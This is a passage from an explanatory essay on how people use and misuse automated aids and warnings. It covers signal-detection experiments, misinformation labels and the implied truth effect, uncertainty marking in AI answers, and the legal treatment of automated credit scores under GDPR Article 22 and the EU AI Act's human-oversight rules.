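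In two of the experiments, the aid gave a colour and a rating of its strength of evidence, such as "Orange 2.14", and people knew that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the other experiment, it gave only the colour.

If the two colours were equally common, people were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but they would have done better by copying the aid without looking at the picture. Across all three experiments, their sensitivity (d′) was 1.0 below what optimal weighting would achieve, 0.7 below the best use of the aid's verdict alone, and 0.3 below following the better judge. They did slightly better than if they had flipped a coin each time they disagreed with the aid.

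The aid's confidence ratings made no detectable difference to how much it helped people. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with ratings and by 0.55 in the one without. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people ignored the ratings to save effort.

This counts against graded outputs, though the experiments could have missed a modest benefit. Even an ideal user would have gained only about 0.3 in d′ from the ratings, and the comparison between the first two experiments does not rule out a true benefit almost that large.

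The ratings were also hard to interpret from the numbers alone. Given how the researchers generated them, a rating of 2.14 meant that the aid was about 99.8% likely to be right, and a rating of 0.3 meant about 71%. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence in an Aided Signal Detection Task*, tested whether a clearer format would help. People used the aid about equally badly whether it expressed its certainty as a raw value, a likelihood ratio (how many times better the evidence fits one colour than the other), a confidence rating, words, or words with a visual scale.

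People did worse in a task more realistic than sorting dots. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, asked people to look for a knife in colour X-rays of passengers' bags, with an aid that gave a plain text verdict and was again right 93% of the time. In three experiments, the researchers varied when the verdict appeared, how certain people were about what the target looked like, and how common knives were. Performance was similar in all three and came closest to that of the coin flip rule, the least efficient they considered.

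### A threshold that moves too little

The leading explanation is that people respond to the aid in the right direction but not strongly enough. An officer working without the aid has a threshold for how suspicious an X-ray must look before they call it a threat. The officer should lower that threshold after an alarm and raise it when there is no alarm.

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later experiment by McCarley's group, gives the ideal size of the change:

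c* = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′person

Here p is the chance of a threat given what the scanner reported, and c* is how far the threshold should move from neutral, in standard deviations. In the example, an alarm makes p 93%, so c* is ln(0.07 / 0.93) / 1.5, or about −1.7. The minus sign means the officer should need less evidence to call a bag a threat. After an alarm, the officer should clear a bag only if it looks more innocent than about five out of six harmless bags.

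People find it hard to shift that far. In the dot experiments, the ideal shift was about 1.2 in each direction, but the average person shifted by 0.5 to 0.6. If the officer in the example also shifted half as far as they should, the pair would be right 91% of the time, two percentage points less than the scanner alone.

The evidence for this explanation isn't conclusive, because Bartlett and McCarley found that another model fitted the data equally well. In that model, each person who disagrees with the aid defers to it at a fixed rate, however clear the picture looks to them. To fit the data, these rates had to be spread evenly from never deferring to always deferring. Bartlett and McCarley thought it unlikely that people varied so much, and earlier experiments had also found that people adjust their thresholds too little.

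If people shift a threshold, they should overrule the aid mostly when they are confident in their own reading of the picture, but if they defer at a fixed rate, their confidence shouldn't matter. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a result that favours the threshold account. The odds that people switched to a conflicting AI recommendation fell by 42% for each extra point of confidence in their first answer. With one more point of confidence, someone who would have switched half the time would switch about 37% of the time. But this was an exploratory analysis of a different task, and the published statistics imply that only about 27 people took part.

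A small shift probably can't explain the whole loss either. According to the supplement's formulas, a typical person in the dot experiments who shifted half the ideal distance would have been right about 93% of the time, not 90%. Some people may have shifted much less than the average, or looked less carefully at the picture once they had the aid's answer.

### Better machines, larger shortfalls

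Improving a scanner increases how far the officer should shift the threshold. For the officer in the example, the ideal shift is about 0.6 with a scanner that is right 70% of the time and 1.7 with one that is right 93% of the time. The ideal shift also grows when the officer's own task gets harder, because c* has the officer's d′ in the denominator. Someone who always moves the threshold by about half a standard deviation would use the weak scanner almost perfectly and the strong one badly.

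Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. Only the two better aids improved people's decisions, yet people came closest to ideal use of the worst aid and fell far short of it with the other two.

Bartlett (2018) points out in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* that the best way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it, so someone who underuses every aid will look sensible with that one without having any special skill at using bad aids. An officer with a d′ of 1.5 loses less than 0.1 in d′ by ignoring a 60% accurate aid, but about 2.3 by ignoring a 96% accurate one.

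In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty between separate groups, with 127 participants in total. People always did worse than they could have with the aid's help. The gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, as expected from the formula. According to the paper, the lost accuracy was substantial, partly because people's reliance on the aid didn't rise enough with its reliability or with their need for it.

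A better aid can still lead to better decisions, but the decisions will improve less than the aid does. The evidence conflicts on whether people benefit more from help on hard tasks than on easy ones, according to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

### Confidence scores that are too high or too low

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed people an AI model's predictions with its confidence in each as a percentage. The percentages helped people trust the model more when it was likely to be right, but didn't by themselves improve people's decisions. To decide better, people also needed knowledge the model lacked, so that they could correct its mistakes.

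If people give good advice too little weight, a designer might be tempted to overstate the system's confidence. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) argues that people can make better final decisions when a model appears more confident than it should. For the officer who moves only half as far as they should, the scanner would have to show about 99.4% to get the right response to an alarm with a 93% chance of being true.

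This trick works only as long as people believe the scores as stated. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people learn to correct misleading scores. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. The colours were equally common, so people had no useful evidence of their own. They had to judge from the confidence alone whether the AI was right, and found out immediately whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time in all four conditions.

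| AI's confidence | Best cut-off for believing it | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | People's accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Believe it only below 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end of the trials, people did as well with overconfident and underconfident scores as with the standard ones. But many couldn't get used to the reversed scale, on which higher confidence meant a lower chance of being right. On that scale, 44% of people failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

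A consistently exaggerated score would therefore probably stop working once people had seen enough outcomes, and they might then discount the machine's accurate scores too. But Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would be harder without immediate feedback, so people at a checkpoint or in a clinic may never learn that the scores are exaggerated.

Their results also narrow down why the ratings in the dot experiments helped so little. People can learn to use a graded score in a few dozen trials if they have no other information, but they seem to have trouble when they also have an impression of their own.

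People's confidence in their own judgement may not stay independent of the machine's. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements drifted towards the confidence the AI displayed, and this could persist after the AI was gone. For most people, the drift could make their confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. It also undermines optimal weighting, which treats the person's judgement as separate evidence. An officer who feels surer because the scanner shows high confidence, and then adds that feeling to the scanner's score, counts the same evidence twice.

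Confidence scores can still be useful. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displaying them made people's reliance on the AI better match whether it was right, while detailed explanations had no immediate effect on reliance. Explanations may even mislead people. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, they made people more confident but not more accurate.

### Cadets, civilians and an adviser "still undergoing testing"

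Training may affect how people respond to an adviser's stated confidence. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In each of ten rounds, participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They usually then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

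The researchers described each adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still being tested. They called these the high-confidence and low-confidence conditions, but neither adviser gave a probability for any particular aircraft.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
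| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets have better-calibrated trust and think military training may be the reason.

The groups differed in other ways, however. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The public also did barely better than chance in the practice rounds, and someone who is guessing loses little by switching to another answer. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The researchers had also made tested and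 untested advisers right equally often, so heeding the description of the adviser couldn't make the cadets more accurate, though it would be sensible in a real unit.

The high rate of rejected advice may be weaker evidence of under-use than it looks, because the number of cases behind it is puzzling. Kahn and colleagues write that they included only cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Each cadet had five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, so the cadets should have received AI advice about 524 times. Roughly half of that advice should have contradicted them, since it was right or wrong at random. Yet the analysis includes 516 cases. If it includes cases in which a cadet already agreed with correct advice, then keeping a right answer would count as rejecting the AI, and 44% would be a large overestimate. The figures for following wrong advice are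 safer, because a person can only switch to an answer they didn't already have.

### Too little trust or too much?

Participants in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments gave an aid too little weight, while participants in the Serengeti and Google DeepMind studies of deferred cases gave too much weight to wrong AI verdicts. The same behaviour can produce both results, depending on how accurate the system is.

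*Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines two measures for cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers to which the person switches, and under-reliance is the share of correct ones to which the person doesn't. An officer who flips a coin at every disagreement scores 50% on both measures however accurate the machine is, but the number of mistakes of each kind changes greatly with the machine's accuracy. The table counts these mistakes per 100 bags for the officer who is right 77% of the time alone.

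| Scanner's accuracy | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Officer's better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10.5 | 2.7 | Follow it |
| 60% | 6.8 | 15.5 | Ignore it |

The AI was right on half of the Serengeti pictures, half of the medical questions in Kim's study and about 60% of the doubtful sentences at Google DeepMind, but it was right 93% of the time in Bartlett and McCarley's main experiments. People may respond in much the same way in all of these studies, adjusting too little to how good each machine is. If so, a researcher could see the same officer waste good advice from an accurate scanner and trust a poor one too much.

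People follow a machine more when they have no evidence of their own, as they did with the strict alarm at the simulated chemical plant. They also follow it more when they have more work. Manzey's students, for example, followed reliable alarms without checking when they had an extra job to do.

People may find it harder to disregard a cue that marks a location than a written verdict. The misplaced red frames that made screeners miss knives may have kept them from looking at the right part of the bag at all. *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) examined a similar risk with cues in augmented-reality headsets. The aid in the knife-search experiments gave only text, so people were free to search the whole image and trust what they found.

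The effect of high stakes is much less certain. Bartlett and McCarley added points for right and wrong answers in one experiment and found no clear improvement, but points are a weak substitute for danger. Kahn and colleagues describe a case of under-use from 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. One case can't show whether stress usually makes people rely on a system more or less, but it does show that operators under pressure don't always defer to the machine.

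Designers may do better to have software combine the officer's judgement with the scanner's score. The officer would rate the X-ray before seeing the score, so that it couldn't influence the rating, and the software would weight the two by their past accuracy. This would require enough bags whose contents had been checked to estimate each officer's accuracy and how often the officer and scanner make the same mistakes. Officers would also have to accept that the combined score will sometimes require them to open a bag they were fairly sure was harmless.

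## What people conclude when there is no warning

Most items that go through a gate get no warning. In the airport example, the scanner raises no alarm for 9,410 of 10,000 bags, and officers have to decide what to conclude from that. A bag that scored far below the threshold looks the same on the screen as one that scored just below it. On a social network, a post that nobody has checked also looks the same as one that was checked and given no label.

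If no post on a site has a label, readers learn nothing from the lack of one. But if they keep seeing posts labelled false, they may start to assume that the unlabelled posts have passed a check.

### False alarms and trust in silence

A baggage scanner checks every bag, so its silence is uncertain only because it can miss something. The NPV measures how often its silence is correct, so an officer's reliance on silence should depend only on the NPV. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) tested whether it does in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by examining how the PPV and NPV of alerts affected people's response times, their confidence and where they set their own cut-off for acting.

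People's compliance with alerts rightly didn't depend on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of non-alerts that are correct. But they relied less on the absence of an alert when the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, was low, even though the PPV doesn't measure how often non-alerts are correct. An officer who has opened a hundred harmless bags that the scanner flagged may therefore also start to double-check the bags it passed.

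This can work against a designer who lowers the threshold to catch more threats. In the airport example, with the lower threshold the scanner misses 1 in 100 dangerous bags instead of 5, but the PPV falls from 16% to 5%. Silence becomes more trustworthy, yet officers may trust it less because of the extra false alarms. Their distrust is reasonable, because frequent false alarms can come from a low threshold or from a scanner that is bad at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, and a bad scanner also misses more threats. An officer who doesn't know the threshold can't tell which is the cause.

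Meyer and colleagues found this effect in people's cut-offs and response times but not in their subjective estimates, so a designer who only asks operators how much they trust the system could miss it.

### What labels do to the posts that carry them

Social networks attach warning labels to posts that fact-checkers have found to be false. Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed the research and concluded that labels reduce both belief in false posts and their spread, though how much depends on the label's design and the post's content. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants and found that the labels worked even on people who distrust fact-checkers. This matters because, according to MIT Sloan, Americans on the political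 right tend to see and share more misinformation than others and to trust fact-checkers less.

Labels don't always work. Bingbing Zhang of the University of Iowa tested two kinds of Twitter label on misinformation about immigration, and neither directly affected how credible people found the post or whether they meant to share it.

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested two warning labels. The small "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" notice, which Facebook introduced after the 2016 US election, lowered the average rated accuracy of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. The word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture lowered the share of false headlines that people would consider sharing from 29.8% to 16.1%. The stamp's prominence may not explain the whole difference between these effects, because belief and sharing are different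 outcomes. Neither experiment included a full-screen warning that readers have to click past, which would be even harder to miss.

### The implied truth effect

Pennycook and colleagues mainly studied how putting a notice on some headlines affects belief in the headlines without one. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no notices. The other group saw the "Disputed" notice on six of the twelve false headlines and rated the headlines without a notice as slightly more accurate than the first group did. The average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. This increase, which the researchers call the implied truth effect, was about a third as large as the effect of the notice itself.

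The second experiment used the red stamp, with 1,568 participants who were willing to share political content online. Each saw 32 headlines, half of them false, and learned at the start that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines. The table shows how many headlines people would consider sharing.

| What people saw | False headlines | True headlines |
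|---|---|---|
| No stamps at all | 29.8% | 40.9% |
| FALSE stamps only: stamped | 16.1% | – |
| FALSE stamps only: unstamped | 36.2% | 44.5% |
| FALSE and TRUE stamps: stamped | 13.7% | 46.0% |
| FALSE and TRUE stamps: unstamped | 26.9% | 35.2% |

When only false headlines were stamped, headlines without a stamp scored higher than they did when no stamps were used. True headlines scored nearly as high without a stamp (44.5%) as with a TRUE stamp (46.0%). Asked afterwards, 38.3% of the people who had seen stamps only on false headlines said they thought the unstamped ones had been checked and verified, although the instructions had explained that unchecked headlines would also have no stamp.

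People were right to trust the unstamped headlines more. In the group that saw only FALSE stamps, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all headlines in the group that saw no stamps. The absence of a stamp therefore had a negative predictive value (NPV) of 80%, and it misled people only about the four unstamped headlines that were false.

Pennycook and colleagues show with Bayes' rule that an ideal reader would draw the same inference. If p is the share of headlines that are true, c is the share that fact-checkers examine, and they make no mistakes, then

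P(true | no label) = p / (p + (1 − p) × (1 − c))

In the experiment, half the items were true and 75% of the false ones carried a warning, so an item without a warning had an 80% chance of being true. If only 10% of the false items had carried a warning, that chance would have been just 53%. The experiment therefore tested the effect under conditions where the absence of a warning was unusually informative. On a real platform, as the researchers say, fact-checkers almost certainly label only a small fraction of the misinformation.

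Pennycook and colleagues estimate that labels increase average belief in false headlines, and the spread of those headlines, if fewer than a third of them are labeled. The figures from the first experiment put the limit nearer a quarter. The estimate assumes that people draw the same conclusion from a missing label however rare labels are, and the researchers concede that the effect may shrink if people think most headlines go unchecked.

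Whether labels lower readers' overall belief in false headlines depends on how much checking readers think takes place. Suppose 10 of every 100 false headlines get a label, and readers would otherwise give each headline a 50% chance of being true. Readers who know how little gets checked lower their belief in the ten labelled headlines to zero and raise it to 53% for the other ninety. Their average belief in false headlines falls from 50% to 47%. Readers who think fact-checkers examine half of all headlines raise their belief in the other ninety to 67%, and their average rises to 60%. Under these assumptions, labels always help readers who know the true share, and the harm comes from overestimating it.

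Delays add to the problem. A leaked email from 2017 indicated that Facebook took more than three days to add its notice to an article after fact-checkers had disputed it. Readers who saw the article in that time could not tell that it would get a notice later.

Both experiments come from the same team and used headlines in a survey, not a real feed. Other research has found a spillover in the opposite direction. According to *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021), Clayton and colleagues found that general warnings about misinformation also lowered belief in true news. The two results are compatible, because a general warning gives readers no way to know which posts to doubt, so they doubt all of them, whereas labels on particular posts make the rest look as if somebody has already checked them.

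### No label on a real photograph

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) found a similar side effect with labels for AI-made images. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, they asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-made or human-made pictures. Labels on the AI-made pictures reduced belief in the false claims beside them. But people also became more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made pictures, and more hesitant to believe true claims shown with labelled AI-made pictures.

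Leaving the human-made pictures unlabelled was correct, since AI hadn't made them. But readers apparently took "not made by AI" to mean "true", even though a real photograph can easily accompany a false claim. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports the reverse mistake with text. Readers distrust a labelled headline even if it is true or a person wrote it, because they assume that AI wrote all of it.

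A missing label doesn't show that a person made the picture, because the uploader may simply not have bothered to declare that it was AI-generated. Höltervennhoff and colleagues explain that most platforms rely on users to declare AI content. Several platforms also check the file for information about the image's origin, but anyone can remove that by taking a screenshot.

How people read a label also depends on what they believe about the rest of the set. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues presented identical Airbnb host profiles as written by either AI or a person. The AI label lowered trust only when people believed the set contained both kinds of profile. Without that belief, they had no more-trusted group to compare the profile with.

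### Marks inside an AI answer

When an AI system marks the doubtful parts of an answer and leaves the rest unmarked, the same ambiguity arises within a single paragraph. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested three ways of marking doubt with 192 people, nearly all graduates and none in a medical job. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of AI answers, four of which were correct. They could also follow links in the answers or search the web.

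Four groups of 48 people read answers with the same text. The first group saw no information about uncertainty. The second saw a bar with one percentage for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage (the researchers call this the relation level). The fourth saw red shading behind individual words, darker where the model was less certain (the token level; tokens are the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time).

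People agreed with the AI on 73% of questions when uncertain words were shaded red, compared with 67% when they saw no uncertainty, although the shading might be expected to make them more careful. Agreement was higher by about the same amount for correct answers (89% versus 83%) and wrong ones (57% versus 52%), so the shading did not make people more accurate.

Perhaps the unshaded words reassured people, although the researchers didn't ask about this. That reassurance would be misplaced, because the shading depends on the probability the model assigned to each word, and nobody has checked the unshaded words against a medical source. If the model assigns a high probability to the wrong drug name, that name stays unshaded. Participants could also move a slider to hide the paler shading, so a sentence might appear unshaded only because its words fell below a threshold the reader had chosen.

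People who saw the diagram agreed with the AI about as often as the group without any marks, but they searched the web on 25% of questions instead of 34%. They also clicked on links less often (32% compared with 56%, though another passage in the paper gives much lower figures for the diagram group). The researchers suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. If so, they were checking the AI's answer against the model's own estimates, because the diagram's percentages were based on them.

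The lost searches may not have mattered much. People with the diagram directed their searches fairly well, searching on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, while the group without marks showed no significant difference. But both groups were about equally accurate, at 65% and 66%. Many people who searched still got the answer wrong, which suggests that the questions were too hard for extra checking to help. The three displays also used different methods of estimating uncertainty, so the differences could come from the method as well as the level of detail.

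In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied longer answers, which readers can't check in full. Their system marks passages that may be wrong, ranks them by how much they need checking and explains what the problem might be. Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 each reviewed one answer with U-Lens and another in which every sentence was labelled as having low, medium or high support. They could check only five items before handing the text to an imaginary teammate.

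With U-Lens, people finished in 22 minutes on average instead of 29. They also used fewer of their five checks on passages without errors (0.13 on average, compared with 1.75).

In interviews, however, six of the 18 worried about reading in fragments and understanding the whole answer less well. One said, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully". Another said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". But a third, when not in a hurry, spent extra effort looking for problems outside the marked passages. These are only remarks, and Mei and colleagues didn't measure how many errors people missed in the unmarked text.

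Checking only the marked passages can still be the better policy. Suppose an answer contains ten errors and the system marks seven of them. A reader who checks only the marked passages misses three, while a reader without marks who catches half of all errors misses five. The marks help on average, but the first reader has no chance of finding the three unmarked errors. If those are the most dangerous ones, because the model assigned them high confidence, the reader may be worse off than the count suggests.

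### Saying what was and wasn't checked

The obvious remedy is to distinguish "checked and fine" from "not checked". Pennycook and colleagues tried this in their second experiment by using TRUE stamps as well as FALSE ones. In the group that saw both stamps, 16.0% of people thought the unstamped headlines had been verified, compared with 38.3% in the group that saw only FALSE stamps, and the implied truth effect disappeared. People who saw both stamps were slightly less willing to share an unstamped false headline than people who saw no stamps.

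The drawback was that people were also less willing to share true headlines without a stamp. They would have shared 35.2% of these under this policy, compared with 40.9% of true headlines when there were no stamps at all. Under the researchers' model, a missing stamp should have become neutral, so people may have treated "unchecked" as a mild warning. This policy would disadvantage a small newspaper whose accurate story no fact-checker has read.

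Stamps that mark claims as TRUE also need more testing. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* notes that research has focused on correcting false claims, with comparatively little work on confirming true ones.

Explaining the policy in words seems to be a weaker remedy. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes the implied truth effect as surviving such an explanation. If this refers to the second experiment, the explanation was unlikely to remove the effect, because people were correctly told that most headlines had been checked, which should have made them trust the unstamped ones more. It would be more useful to test whether readers stop treating a missing warning as approval when they are told that fact-checkers examine, say, one headline in twenty.

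People who work with alarms seem to benefit from knowing how often the absence of an alarm is correct. In Du's drone experiment, students who knew this rate for a detector checked fewer of the scenes where it gave no alarm, and scored higher, than students who had to work the rate out from the detector's hit and correct-rejection rates. The builders of a gate that examines every item can give users this rate if they have measured it under realistic conditions.

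Mei and colleagues recommend that AI systems communicate clearly what they have and haven't checked in an answer, but they didn't test such a statement. It would have to be specific to be of much use. For example, "Names and dates checked against Wikipedia, causes not checked" would show readers which parts still need attention. Anthropic's promise to announce every switch to a weaker model is similar, because users can then take the lack of a notice to mean that no switch occurred.

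An explicit all-clear can also make people look less carefully, as the radiologists in the German mammography study may have done with scans that the software had tagged normal. The tag is partly meant to save time, but a cancer on a wrongly tagged scan may get less attention than it would with no tag.

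## Who is responsible when a score is treated as a decision

When a gate blocks an item, the person who wanted it knows that somebody has refused them. When the gate lets the item through with a warning, the recipient makes the final choice and tends to be blamed if it goes wrong. In the Philadelphia drug trial, the ethics board treated the delays caused by the software's block as a problem with the trial. When a pharmacist only phoned the clinician, any bleeding would have looked like the clinician's mistake.

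Leaving the choice to the recipient can be reasonable, since the recipient may have information that the software lacks. But recipients often get the responsibility without the means to exercise it. For example, Turnitin's asterisk leaves the teacher to decide whether to accuse a student, but gives the teacher very little information to base that decision on.

### Why warnings multiply

A company that gets less blame for harm it warned about has a reason to warn too often. Suppose it loses 100 when an item without a warning harms someone, 10 when the item had a warning, and 0.1 in annoyed customers for each warning it shows. A warning reduces the loss from harm by 90, so the company gains by adding one whenever the chance of harm is above about 0.1%.

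Readers need far fewer warnings than the company has reason to give. If a harm is 20 times as bad for the reader as the effort of a check that prevents it, the check is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is above 5%. Warnings on items with a 0.1% to 5% chance of harm protect the company and mostly waste the reader's time. Readers also learn from them to skip the warnings that matter, but the company is still protected when that happens.

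The figures are invented, but Zirk and colleagues suspected alarm makers of a similar motive. The incentive would weaken if courts and regulators gave a company no credit for a warning it puts on nearly everything.

### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders and other firms. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but declined to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions.

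The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The main question concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU worked through its three conditions:

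1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The judges read the term broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically.
3. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person similarly significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank that receives too low a score refuses the loan "in almost all cases", and the CJEU held that this was enough.

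SCHUFA's score was therefore an automated decision in its own right, provided that the bank drew strongly on it.

The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant would have no one to explain the score. SCHUFA wouldn't have to, because it wouldn't have made a decision, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

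Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

### What calling an output "advisory" achieves

A company can't escape Article 22 just by calling its score advisory, because the score's status depends on what recipients do with it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary forum, found it less clear that a SCHUFA score is a decision than that the other conditions applied. It also noted that the CJEU had relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave. The CJEU set no minimum for how often recipients must follow a score. Article 22 applies if a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but it is unclear whether it would apply if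 the bank overruled three low scores in ten.

The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and advice at another, and the company that produces it may not know which. The difference could depend on workload. In Manzey's experiments, students given an extra task followed most of the fairly reliable alarms without checking them. If loan officers behave similarly, a bank that cuts its staff could turn the score from advice into a decision without anybody changing the software.

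A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the bank relies on the score, though. A loan officer who reads every file carefully will still usually agree with an accurate score. A better test is what the officer decides when the file conflicts with the score.

The CJEU went further in a case that began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must get an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision, and handing over the algorithm isn't enough. It may help to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Someone who learns that they would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill can check whether the bill was theirs. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must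 show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

Regulators have since applied these rulings. datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian case in which an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute. In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority found that no human had been involved. It held that both the supplier and KSV1870, the credit agency that produced the score, had made automated decisions.

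The supplier could rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. KSV1870 couldn't, because it had no contract with the customer, and the authority barred it from scoring that customer for automated decisions without consent. KSV1870 was therefore in a weaker legal position than the supplier, even though it only provided the score and the supplier turned the customer away. The same month, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining its automated refusals of credit cards.

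SCHUFA has introduced a simpler scoring model and a free online account where people can see their data and score, according to PwC Legal.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 22 applies to decisions made without people, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what people need if they are to supervise a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the amended law, a provider must supply the system in such a way that its overseers can:

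- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

The provider has to enable overseers to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate", but that doesn't guarantee that they will succeed. Misplaced frames misled the airport screeners in Huegli's experiment despite a warning, so awareness of a bias offers limited protection. Article 14 also singles out only over-reliance, but people who give a good system too little weight, as Bartlett and McCarley's volunteers did, make avoidable mistakes too.

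In the EU, nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border control, even though facial-recognition leads have led to wrongful arrests in the United States. Having two checkers also protects people less than it seems to if both compare the same two similar faces.

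These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), so lenders have until December 2027 to comply, although Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to them.

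The amendments also weakened companies' duty to ensure, as far as they can, that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Companies now have to "support the development" of that knowledge but needn't guarantee any particular level, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. This makes it less certain that the people overseeing a system will know how to read its output.

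### Can a human overseer make a bad system acceptable?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm. He examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

His first objection is that people can't do what these policies expect. London police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often made the opposite mistake with software that assesses defendants' risk, overruling its recommendations to release people. Training and explicit instructions to check a system don't eliminate automation bias.

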